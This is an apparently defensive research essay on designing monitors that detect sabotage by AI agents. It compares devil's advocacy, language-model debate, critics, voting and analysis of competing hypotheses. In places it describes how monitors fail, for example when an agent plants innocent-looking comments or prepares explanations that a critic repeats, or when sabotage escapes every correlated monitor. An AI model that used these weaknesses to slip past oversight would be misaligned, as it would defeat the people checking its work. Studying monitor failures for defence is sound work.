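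A devil's advocate seems to help with at least some hidden profiles. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. Each group had to combine its members' clues to identify the culprit in a murder mystery by Stasser. Roberto (2012) says in *Devil's Advocates*, a blog post about the experiment, that the researchers told the advocate to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. These instructions cover both opposition and a wider search. Either could have brought out the missing clues, and the researchers did not watch what the advocates did.

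Greitemeyer and colleagues tested a stricter requirement to argue and got a less encouraging result. They put 84 students into groups of three and gave each group four decisions to make, such as which flat to rent. Half the groups discussed freely. In the other half, each member had to argue for one of the three options for three minutes, whatever they believed, and then switch to another until everyone had argued for all three. This differs from ordinary devil's advocacy, but it ensured that somebody argued for the right answer at every stage.

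The groups with assigned roles mentioned 60% of the available facts, compared with 53% in free discussion, but their decisions were no better. Across both conditions, groups chose correctly in only 7% of the hidden-profile tasks, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They never found the right answer unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. In 91% of the cases where the members' initial opinions allowed a prediction, the group chose what most of them had wanted before the discussion.

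With 14 groups in each condition, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on decisions, though the 7% rate makes a large effect unlikely. The students heard a case for the right answer and learned more of the facts that supported it, but this had little influence on their decisions. In regression analyses, initial preferences predicted the quality of a group's choice, but the share of privately held facts it discussed did not.

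### Disagreement that is real

Perhaps the problem is that the dissent was insincere. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested sincere disagreement with a hidden-profile task about hiring an airline pilot. Each participant read six facts about each of four candidates and chose a favourite. In these facts, the best candidate had three strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and two weaknesses. In the full set of facts, the best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. The researchers then formed groups of three based on which candidates the participants had chosen.

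| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Having a member who was right helped most, but disagreement seemed to help even when everyone was wrong. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.044), and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.065. Disagreement had a clearer effect on the discussions. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 in groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the facts rather than 54%, so they heard more about the candidate nobody had wanted.

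Dissent helped these groups by getting members to share what they knew. Groups that already had all the facts (the last row) didn't need it. A single monitor that can read an agent's whole record is closer to those groups because its information isn't split between members, though it may still overlook a fact in a long record.

Only a few experiments compare sincere and assigned dissent directly. In the first of two that Nemeth describes, participants discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favoured less than $150,000. Each participant learned that two other members agreed with them. In the dissent conditions, a third member argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's real opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for it. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, so the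 dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position. The advocate seems to have given them practice at defending what they already believed.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether an advocate's belief matters separately from being assigned the role. An accomplice typed the same scripted arguments about a management problem in every condition, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. In the devil's advocate conditions, the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. After eight rounds, participants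 suggested as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate, which did not differ from each other.

Other research is more favourable to devil's advocacy. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start, while others were split two against one, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did, and confidence appeared to explain an important part of the effect. *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001) summarises related work in which devil's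 advocacy reduced the bias, but by less than real disagreement. For reducing this bias, a devil's advocate is therefore probably better than no opposition.

Genuine disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied whether groups keep putting money into a losing option. Groups that both disagreed at the start and had a devil's advocate were less prone to this, possibly because the formal role makes it easier for people with real doubts to voice them.

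### Why people discount an assigned argument

Nemeth offers several reasons why listeners may dismiss a devil's advocate. They usually don't know how much of the argument the advocate believes. They also know that the advocate is playing a part, so there is little point in trying to change that person's mind. And an advocate who was told to disagree shows none of the courage it takes to oppose a group voluntarily.

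The 2001 experiment helps to choose between these explanations. The problem persisted even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument, so uncertainty about the advocate's beliefs can't be the whole cause. Half-hearted delivery can't explain it either, because every dissenter typed the same words. The best explanation is that volunteering the argument matters in itself. A person who risks annoying the group probably feels strongly, and listeners may reasonably take that as a sign that they have missed something. An argument made at the experimenter's request doesn't give them that sign, even if the speaker happens to agree with it.

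Sincere dissenters can still be wrong. Team B's members sincerely disagreed with the official estimates of Soviet strength, but many of their own claims were incorrect. Nemeth argues that dissent improves other people's thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken, and the 26% in the pilot experiment gives this some support.

A more demanding kind of assignment might avoid the discount. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth gives the example of the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the firm researches a stock and decides to buy it, it requires a memo on why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write and runs to several pages, and its writer has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth calls this "about as close as you could get" to real dissent without a dissenter.

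The suggestion is plausible, but the interview includes no comparison with similar decisions made without a memo. If the memo works, it probably does so by changing how its author thinks. Several days of writing may lead the author to check figures that nobody had checked before, whereas ten minutes of scripted objections require no new research. An adversarial monitor is in much the same position as the memo's author, because it has to build its own case against the work. The experiments on how listeners react to an advocate provide little evidence on whether building the case helps.

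### What the outcome measures miss

Most of these experiments did not measure how well people find faults. In the planning studies, judges rated the quality of recommendations and assumptions. Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and solutions, and the work on biased search recorded which information people wanted to see. A devil's advocate could improve all of these and still miss a harmful line of code.

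Counting ideas is an especially misleading way to judge whether adversarial roles would help AI monitors. Someone planning a strategy can ignore nine poor suggestions and use the tenth, but every suspicion a monitor raises about harmless code is a false alarm, or at least a claim that somebody must check. The 2001 experiment also rated the solutions for quality, but a good solution to a management problem is very different from a correct accusation.

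Some early experiments did use tasks with right answers. Cosier and others asked people to predict a company's price-to-earnings ratio (share price relative to profits) from other financial figures. Devil's advocacy did at least as well as dialectical inquiry. Schweiger and Finger (1984) doubted that these studies were a fair test, partly because the order in which people received the material may have affected the results. The task also has no equivalent of a harmless item that an advocate could wrongly flag, since every prediction is off by some amount.

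The murder mystery is closer to sabotage detection, because it has a culprit and the evidence is scattered. But there is always a culprit, so the task can't show whether a group that became more willing to accuse people would also accuse someone when no crime had taken place. The pilot task has a similar limitation. Groups' first impressions nearly always favored the wrong candidate, so anything that made groups abandon those impressions would tend to look helpful.

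Arguing for every option might simply make groups distrust their first impressions. To test for this, Greitemeyer and colleagues included a fourth task in which the obvious answer was correct. Groups chose correctly 89% of the time, with no significant difference between assigned roles and free discussion. Assigned roles also did not help groups correct wrong first impressions in this experiment.

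## Opposing roles among language models

People tend to discount an argument that the speaker had to make, and the same can happen to arguments from language models that take sides. In the usual arrangement, called debate, two models argue about whether a piece of work is harmful or faulty, and a third model, the judge, decides.

### What an argument can tell the judge

By Bayes' rule, the judge should add the log-likelihood ratio of each message it reads to its log-odds of sabotage (the logarithm of the odds):

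log-odds after = log-odds before + ln [P(message if sabotage) / P(message if honest)]

If a prosecutor model writes an equally convincing accusation about every item, the accusation is as probable for honest work as for sabotage. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the judge should ignore the accusation, however convincing it is.

Advocates become useful if the truth is easier to argue for. Suppose the prosecutor finds a strong case against 80% of sabotaged items but only 40% of honest ones, while the defender finds a strong case for 80% of honest items and 40% of sabotaged ones. A strong accusation then doubles the odds of sabotage, and a weak one divides them by three (20% against 60%). If 10% of items are sabotaged, and the strength of one argument doesn't depend on the other once we know the truth, the judge should conclude:

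| Accusation | Defence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 6 | 40% |
| Strong | Strong | 1 | 10% |
| Weak | Weak | 1 | 10% |
| Weak | Strong | 1/6 | 1.8% |

A judge that flagged only the items in the top row would catch 48% of sabotage and flag 8% of honest work, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. This sensitivity comes entirely from the advocates' difficulty in arguing for something false.

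A real judge may give an argument the wrong weight. If accusations are uninformative but the judge doubles the odds of sabotage after each one, it in effect lowers its threshold for flagging items and still ranks them in the same order. If the accusations also vary in persuasiveness for reasons unrelated to sabotage, they add noise to the judge's evidence and make its ranking less accurate. Noise with the same variance as the original evidence would cut d′ from 1.90 to 1.34.

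### Competitive, consensus-seeking and collaborative debate

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of debate on RealMistake, a test in which models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers to three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. Each task has 140 answers, and about 62% of them contain a mistake. The mistakes are unintentional, so the test measures error detection rather than sabotage detection.

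In competitive debate, two models defend opposite verdicts and each tries to persuade the judge. One of them has to argue that there is no mistake even if both have detected one. In consensus-seeking debate, the models read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree.

The researchers designed collaborative debate themselves. The debaters still defend different verdicts, but they are instructed to seek the truth together. Each must supply evidence the other has missed, concede correct points, name a weakness in its own argument and state its confidence. A program checks that their quotations match the text. The models debate only if their initial verdicts differ.

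The table gives average F2 scores for the six pairs of models. F2 combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the hit rate) as 5PR/(4P + R), which gives more weight to recall. The first model in each pair is also the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
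| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Chen and colleagues report losses from competitive debate of 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs. The scores in their main table imply larger losses, of 18 to 57 points on five pairs and 2 points on the sixth. The competitive score also depended heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama as judge raised it by 24 points but changed the collaborative score by only 0.1.

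F2 is a poor guide to discrimination, however. Because most of the answers contain mistakes, a monitor that flagged every answer would score about 89, higher than any average in the table. The published F1 and F2 scores together determine how many answers each method flagged, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the maths problems:

| Method | Mistakes caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | Precision | Recall | F2 | d′ |
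|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 66% | 98% | 89.1 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 83% | 85% | 84.7 | 1.61 |
| Competitive | 30 | 4 | 88% | 34% | 39.3 | 1.04 |
| Consensus | 83 | 29 | 74% | 95% | 90.2 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative | 84 | 32 | 72% | 97% | 90.5 | 1.56 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 62% | 100% | 89.1 | 0 |

With so few items, each d′ is uncertain by at least about half a unit. Even so, competitive debate seems mainly to have made the judge (GPT-4o-mini) far more reluctant to flag anything. On the other two tasks, however, its d′ fell to about zero or below, so it did lose its ability to discriminate there.

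The two models working alone must have caught at least 72 of the same mistakes (85 + 74 − 87). Competitive debate caught only 30, so it missed at least 42 mistakes that both models caught alone. This is a serious failure for a monitor, because the model assigned to defend the work persuaded the judge to reject correct flags.

Collaborative debate avoided this failure, but it is less clear that it improved detection. With this pair, its d′ was no higher than DeepSeek-R1's alone on any of the three tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the pair with the highest score, it flagged more than 90% of all answers. It caught about 245 of the 259 mistakes and wrongly flagged about 138 of the 161 correct answers, while GPT-4o-mini alone caught about 228 mistakes and wrongly flagged about 121 correct answers. The d′ is about 0.5 in both cases, so the debate's higher F2 came mostly from flagging more answers.

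In the transcripts, competing debaters invented requirements that the task didn't contain or misread real ones, and they described sound answers in terms such as "fundamentally flawed". This may explain why competition went so badly. When an independent rater checked claims about the disputed answers, competitive debate had the largest share that the evidence contradicted, and collaborative debate had the largest share that it supported. Consensus-seeking models often repeated each other almost word for word and settled their disagreements with little regard to which of them was right.

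### What theory says about competition

Chen and colleagues also prove that if debaters in a competitive debate settle into the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, even the best possible judge has the same error rate as it could achieve from the models' initial answers alone. In this equilibrium, which game theorists call "babbling", the debaters' messages are the same whatever the truth is. A debater gains nothing by deviating, because it is rewarded only for the verdict and is penalized no more for a false message than for a true one.

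The result shows only that competition doesn't guarantee an improvement, and other equilibria may exist in which the arguments are informative. It also can't explain the large losses in the experiment, which require a judge that believes arguments it should ignore. An ideal judge could ignore the debate and do no worse than before.

The assumption that debaters can lie without penalty also matters. A false quotation is less useful when a program checks quotations, and a debater who has to supply an input that crashes the code can't make one up. The companion result, that collaboration never hurts and can help, assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, but prompting them to do so doesn't ensure that they want to.

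Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies as cases where competitive debate was informative. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that models are more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer, the condition that made advocates useful in the worked example. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges with stronger debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes this evidence as more mixed. Khan's team found gains when the judge could not see the passage under discussion, but weaker gains when it could. Kenton's team found small or no gains when the judge had all the information. Debaters who quote a hidden passage give the judge new evidence, so a monitor that can already read an agent's code and actions has less to gain from them.

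### A critic who may agree

One remedy is to stop requiring the critic to oppose the solver. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a problem and defend its solution, and let a critic decide whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested this setup on 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, and compared it with a judge that heard only from the solver.

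The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, raising macro-F1 (an average that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions) by 7 to 16 points. In these pairings, judges became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions while rejecting about as many of the right ones as before.

The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge largely stopped doing its own checks. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own verification in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both problems occurred together, five pairings are too few to establish whether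 the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict after the full debate as after opening statements alone 94–99% of the time. Their scores were also within 3 points of the critic's own score. A system designer could therefore skip the debate and use the stronger model as the monitor, unless a separate judge is needed for some reason, such as distrust of the stronger model.

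### Challenging the work and challenging the flags

So far the critic has mostly looked for faults in the work, but it can also look for faults in the monitor's accusations. The first role tends to produce more flags and the second tends to remove them, so they shift the threshold for flagging in opposite directions. Either role can make it easier to distinguish sabotage from honest work if the critic has better evidence than the monitor did.

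*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta et al., 2026) tested whether a critic could improve a model's error flags in data cleaning. On the MaTElDa benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet listed the cells in a table that it thought contained errors. A second agent challenged the list against the table, and Claude then revised it. Across 100 tables, average precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685 and average recall from 0.172 to 0.441. For every 100 real errors, the model alone found roughly 17 and raised 44 false alarms, while with the critic it found roughly 44 and raised 20. The critic therefore improved discrimination between errors and correct cells.

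Removing false alarms can't fully explain the improvement, because recall also rose, and deleting flags can't raise recall. The exchange must also have led the first agent to flag errors it had missed, perhaps because it had to look at the table again. Some of the gain on this benchmark came from better formatting rather than argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 31 points of F1 (a score that weights precision and recall equally), but working alone it had given unreadable output for most tables. Stricter formatting instructions reduced the gain to about one point.

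On another benchmark, MMTU, the critic raised Claude's score for error detection only from 0.820 to 0.840, and the 95% interval ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 16. One likely reason is that Claude was already doing well. Parmar and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. Let g be the share of outputs that were already correct, k the share that the critic judges correctly, and r the chance that the first agent successfully repairs an error once the critic has found it. Criticism helps when

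(1 − g) × k × r > g × (1 − k)

The left side counts the errors that the critic corrects, and the right side counts the correct outputs that it makes wrong. Deleting a false alarm fully corrects the error, so r is 1 for a critic that reviews flags. The condition then reduces to k > g, which means the critic must be right more often than the flags are.

Suppose a critic is right 80% of the time and reviews 100 flags. If 28 flags are correct, it removes about 58 of the 72 false alarms and loses about 6 real detections. If 90 are correct, it removes 8 of the 10 false alarms and loses 18 real detections. The condition treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but someone worried about sabotage might not accept even the first trade. Parmar and colleagues say the condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect in all nine of their tasks, but this support is weakened because they mostly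 labelled k as "high" or "low" from the nature of the task instead of measuring it.

The critic doesn't need to be hostile. In a separate comparison on MaTElDa, an aggressive critic raised F1 by 18.5 points, one without the adversarial language by 21.9, and a constructive one by 27.2. The last two results come from only 20 tables, so the order could easily change, but the comparison gives no evidence that aggression helps.

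An aggressive critic lowered performance on a related task, in which the first agent wrote a series of data-cleaning steps. The critic raised 23.5 objections per task, compared with 2.9 for a critic told only to verify. The first agent accepted 95% of the aggressive critic's objections, and about half of the steps it then added addressed problems that didn't exist. The score was 0.743 with an aggressive critic that could only write text, compared with 0.814 for a single agent. It rose to 0.867 when the critic could run code on the data and the first agent acted only on objections that cited evidence. Giving the single agent the same tools did not help (0.801), so the separate critic did contribute something here.

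Agarwal instructed critics to disprove reports of security flaws in real software. The critics saw only the claim in each report, so that the accuser's reasoning wouldn't influence them. The critics and later checks eliminated about 135 of 171 reports. Several of the remaining reports were real vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many of the rejected ones were real, so the 79% rejection rate doesn't measure how well the critics told real flaws from false ones.

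Some systems put both roles into a mock trial. In VulTrial, which *TitanCA* (2026) uses to confirm suspected flaws, a "security researcher" argues that the code is vulnerable and a "code author" defends it. A moderator summarises the exchange, and a review board decides. According to *AEGIS* (2026), VulTrial's own evaluation found that more rounds of debate made it less accurate, as the two sides kept making concessions to each other.

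Using a critic to challenge a monitor's flags is risky when the monitor is looking for sabotage, because the agent may have prepared an innocent explanation for its actions. If the critic repeats that explanation without checking it, the system will clear work that the monitor was right to flag.

### Debate that overturns correct verdicts

Discussion can also lead models to abandon correct answers even when nobody assigns them sides. In Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, groups of three models answered questions, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. The researchers compared the majority answer before and after discussion for ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models on three sets of questions.

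Accuracy fell after discussion in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, on general knowledge questions, in a group with one Llama and two Mistral models. Discussion sometimes helped, particularly on arithmetic, where one group rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. They were most likely to give up a correct answer when neither of the other models shared it.

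Telling the models that they would receive a payoff for correct answers did not fix this, and in many cases made it worse. These are small, older models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But the pattern is a concern for any group of monitors in which only one notices well-hidden sabotage.

### Pooling independent monitors

A simpler way to use several models is to collect their verdicts separately and count votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with debate among five copies of the same small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single model, 76.9% for a majority vote, and between 65.5% and 73.8% for the nine versions of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 62.0% for a single model, 72.4% for voting, and between 56.7% and 69.9% for debate. Voting also took less computation, because every debate starts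 by collecting the same five answers and then generates more.

There is a mathematical explanation for why exchanging answers may not make models more accurate on average. Suppose each model gives the right answer 60% of the time and treats the others' answers as evidence. On average, 60% of those answers will be right, which matches the model's existing belief, so its expected belief in the right answer stays at 60% after every round (a process called a martingale). The proof assumes that models only count each other's answers, so it doesn't cover a critic who points to evidence that a reader can check.

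Voting helps more when the monitors make different mistakes, and it changes nothing if they all make the same ones. If three monitors each catch 60% of sabotage and flag 5% of honest work, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches 64.8% of sabotage and flags only 0.7% of honest work, which raises d′ from 1.90 to about 2.83.

Averaging suspicion scores shows what happens between these extremes. If n equally good monitors have errors with correlation ρ, the equal-variance model gives

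pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Monitors | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 2.56 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of monitors would only reach about 2.68.

Real models' errors are clearly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This measure doesn't transfer directly to monitors, because a monitor's verdict has only two options, so two mistaken monitors always agree. The relevant measure for monitors is how often they are wrong about the same item.

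Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a perfect referee sided with the correct model whenever two models disagreed about a mistake in RealMistake. Depending on the pair and the task, this would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. Models from different companies tended to complement each other more.

No such referee exists, and voting captures only part of the benefit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Equal votes let many weaker models outvote a strong one. Sampling one model repeatedly may help even less. On MaTElDa, a vote among five Claude answers scored an F1 of 0.176, slightly below a single answer's 0.191, because the samples missed the same errors. The critic that checked cells against the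 table scored 0.465, though it used more than twice as many tokens as the vote.

On RealMistake, Chen and colleagues gave voting more model calls by sampling both models repeatedly. Its average F2 levelled off at about 82 by 28 calls, and collaborative debate scored higher with fewer calls. But extra flags tend to raise F2 on this test, and voting can also produce them if fewer votes are required for a flag. In the example of three independent monitors, flagging whenever any one objects would catch 93.6% of sabotage and flag 14.3% of honest work. A fair comparison would adjust the number of votes required until debate and voting had the same false-alarm rate.

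A system can also combine independent review with debate. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), three agents look for vulnerabilities separately, using different styles of reasoning, and debate only if their verdicts conflict. This keeps the initial verdicts independent and reserves the extra work of debate for disputed cases. However, the debate can't catch sabotage that all three agents miss, because it doesn't take place when they agree.

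## Weighing sabotage against innocent explanations: analysis of competing hypotheses

A monitor can also weigh both sides of a case without anyone arguing for either. It can list the possible explanations for a piece of work, check each clue against all of them, and pick the explanation that fits best. Intelligence analysts call this procedure analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which was based on articles he wrote for internal use at the agency. He wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

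ACH seems well suited to sabotage detection because it would make the monitor explicitly consider honest error, which the pentester prompt never does. Governments have also adopted it widely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, a US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. In its 2009 handbook, the US government calls ACH "a highly effective technique when there is a large amount of data", but the handbook cites no evidence for this, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018).

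### The eight steps and the matrix

In the version that Mandel and colleagues tested, the analyst works through eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, preferably so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. In each cell, rate how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
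4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something different.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

In step 3, the analyst rates each piece of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next piece. Heuer intended this to keep the analyst focused on the evidence rather than on a favourite hypothesis.

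Step 5 is the strangest part, because it ignores all the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. Mandel and colleagues compare a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 with a rival rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The first fits four of the five clues very well, and the second fits only one, weakly. ACH still ranks the second higher, because it adds up only the negative ratings, which total −1 rather than −2. They suspect that this rule comes from misapplying Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. Although one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, a single contrary clue rarely disproves a claim about a particular event, such as that an agent sabotaged a file.

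### Counting inconsistencies compared with Bayes' rule

The function described at the start decides who may open a file, but it misses one case. Suppose honest errors are 99 times as common as sabotage among gaps like this, and the monitor notices three clues. The percentages in the table are invented, and the last two columns show how an analyst might reasonably fill in the matrix.

| Clue | Chance if sabotage | Chance if honest error | Likelihood ratio | Rating for sabotage | Rating for honest error |
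|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tested every case except the missing one | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| The gap exposes files that the agent had tried to open earlier | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| The agent's summary does not mention this function | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Combined | | | 12 | 0 | −3 |

If the clues are independent once we know the explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 2 × 3 × 2. The odds become 12 to 99, so the probability of sabotage is 12/111, or about 11%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such gaps, 100 are sabotage and 9,900 are honest errors. All three clues appear in about 14 of the sabotage cases and 119 of the honest errors.

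The matrix ranks sabotage first, with a total of 0 against −3 for honest error. It would do so whatever the base rate, because none of the eight steps uses one. Bayes' rule would have given a 92% probability of sabotage if sabotage and honest error had been equally common, and about 1% if honest errors had been 999 times as common.

A monitor could largely correct for ignoring the base rate by treating the gap between the two columns as a suspicion score and flagging only very large gaps. But the way ACH counts evidence can also put items in the wrong order, because no clue can count for more than 2 in the matrix, while Bayes' rule gives strong clues much more weight than weak ones.

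Suppose another agent leaves the same gap, and the only clue is a note explaining how to exploit it, which is 50 times as likely under sabotage as under honest error. Bayes' rule gives a 34% chance of sabotage, three times as high as in the first case. But the matrix can score honest error no lower than −2 on a single clue, so the second case looks less suspicious than the first. Moving the threshold can't correct that ranking, so a monitor that scored work this way would be somewhat worse at distinguishing sabotage from honest error.

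The ratings are also ambiguous, because ACH doesn't define "consistent". The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. By that standard, the second clue in the table is unlikely under both explanations (30% and 10%). An analyst could mark it as inconsistent with both and then remove it in step 4 as unhelpful, even though it is the strongest of the three clues.

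Mandel and colleagues describe a related problem with the choice between −1 and −2. Suppose two analysts agree that five clues count weakly against one hypothesis and three count more strongly against another. One analyst rates each of the stronger clues −2 and gets totals of −5 and −6. The other saves −2 for extreme cases, rates those clues −1, and gets −5 and −3. The analysts therefore rank the hypotheses in opposite orders even though they agree about the evidence.

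Step 5 of ACH might help against a saboteur because evidence that is merely consistent with honest error does not count in its favor. An agent can easily add such signs of innocence, for example a friendly comment in the code. But under Bayes' rule, a comment that a saboteur would add as often as an honest agent is not evidence of innocence either.

### When clues depend on each other

The calculation above multiplied the three ratios, which is correct only if the clues are independent under each explanation. They may not be. For example, the agent may have forgotten about the missing case, and therefore neither tested it nor mentioned the function in its summary. If the third clue is always present when the first is, it adds no information. The combined ratio then falls from 12 to 6 and the probability of sabotage from 11% to about 6%, while the score in the matrix stays at −3.

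Dependence between clues can also make them stronger evidence together. Suppose untested cases and incomplete summaries are both fairly common in honest work but rarely occur together, so that only 5% of honest errors show both, instead of the 12% expected if they were independent. If 48% of sabotage cases still show both, the pair multiplies the odds of sabotage by 9.6 rather than 4, and the probability of sabotage rises to about 23%. A series of small errors that all favour the same outcome could be suspicious for this reason, even if each looks innocent alone.

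ACH has no step to account for either kind of dependence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin. People using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious. A language model could easily make this mistake, because it can describe one oddity in a piece of code in several ways and give each description its own row.

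### A randomised trial with intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran the most informative test of ACH. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience and randomly assigned half to take an ACH course before the experiment and use the method during it. The other half took the course afterwards and could work however they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that Acanda made up 5% of the population, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. They also knew 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each was in each tribe. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

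The base rates matter a lot here, as in the sabotage example. An analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the base rates would rank Acanda as the most likely tribe, at 36%, when it is the least likely.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, later examined the same analysts' written working. The table combines results from the two papers. Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not score every analyst on every measure.

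| Measure | ACH | No set method | Effect of ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a clue's rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | Better |
| Took account of how well clues separate the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 | Better |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 | Better |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | No clear difference |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 | No clear difference |
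| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points | Possibly worse |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | Possibly worse |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | Worse |
| Final answer matched the analyst's own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | Worse |

ACH clearly helped analysts recognise useful clues, but their probabilities were no more accurate than those of the untrained group. The untrained group's error was an estimated 4 points or so lower, with a 95% interval from 11 points lower to 2 points higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely.

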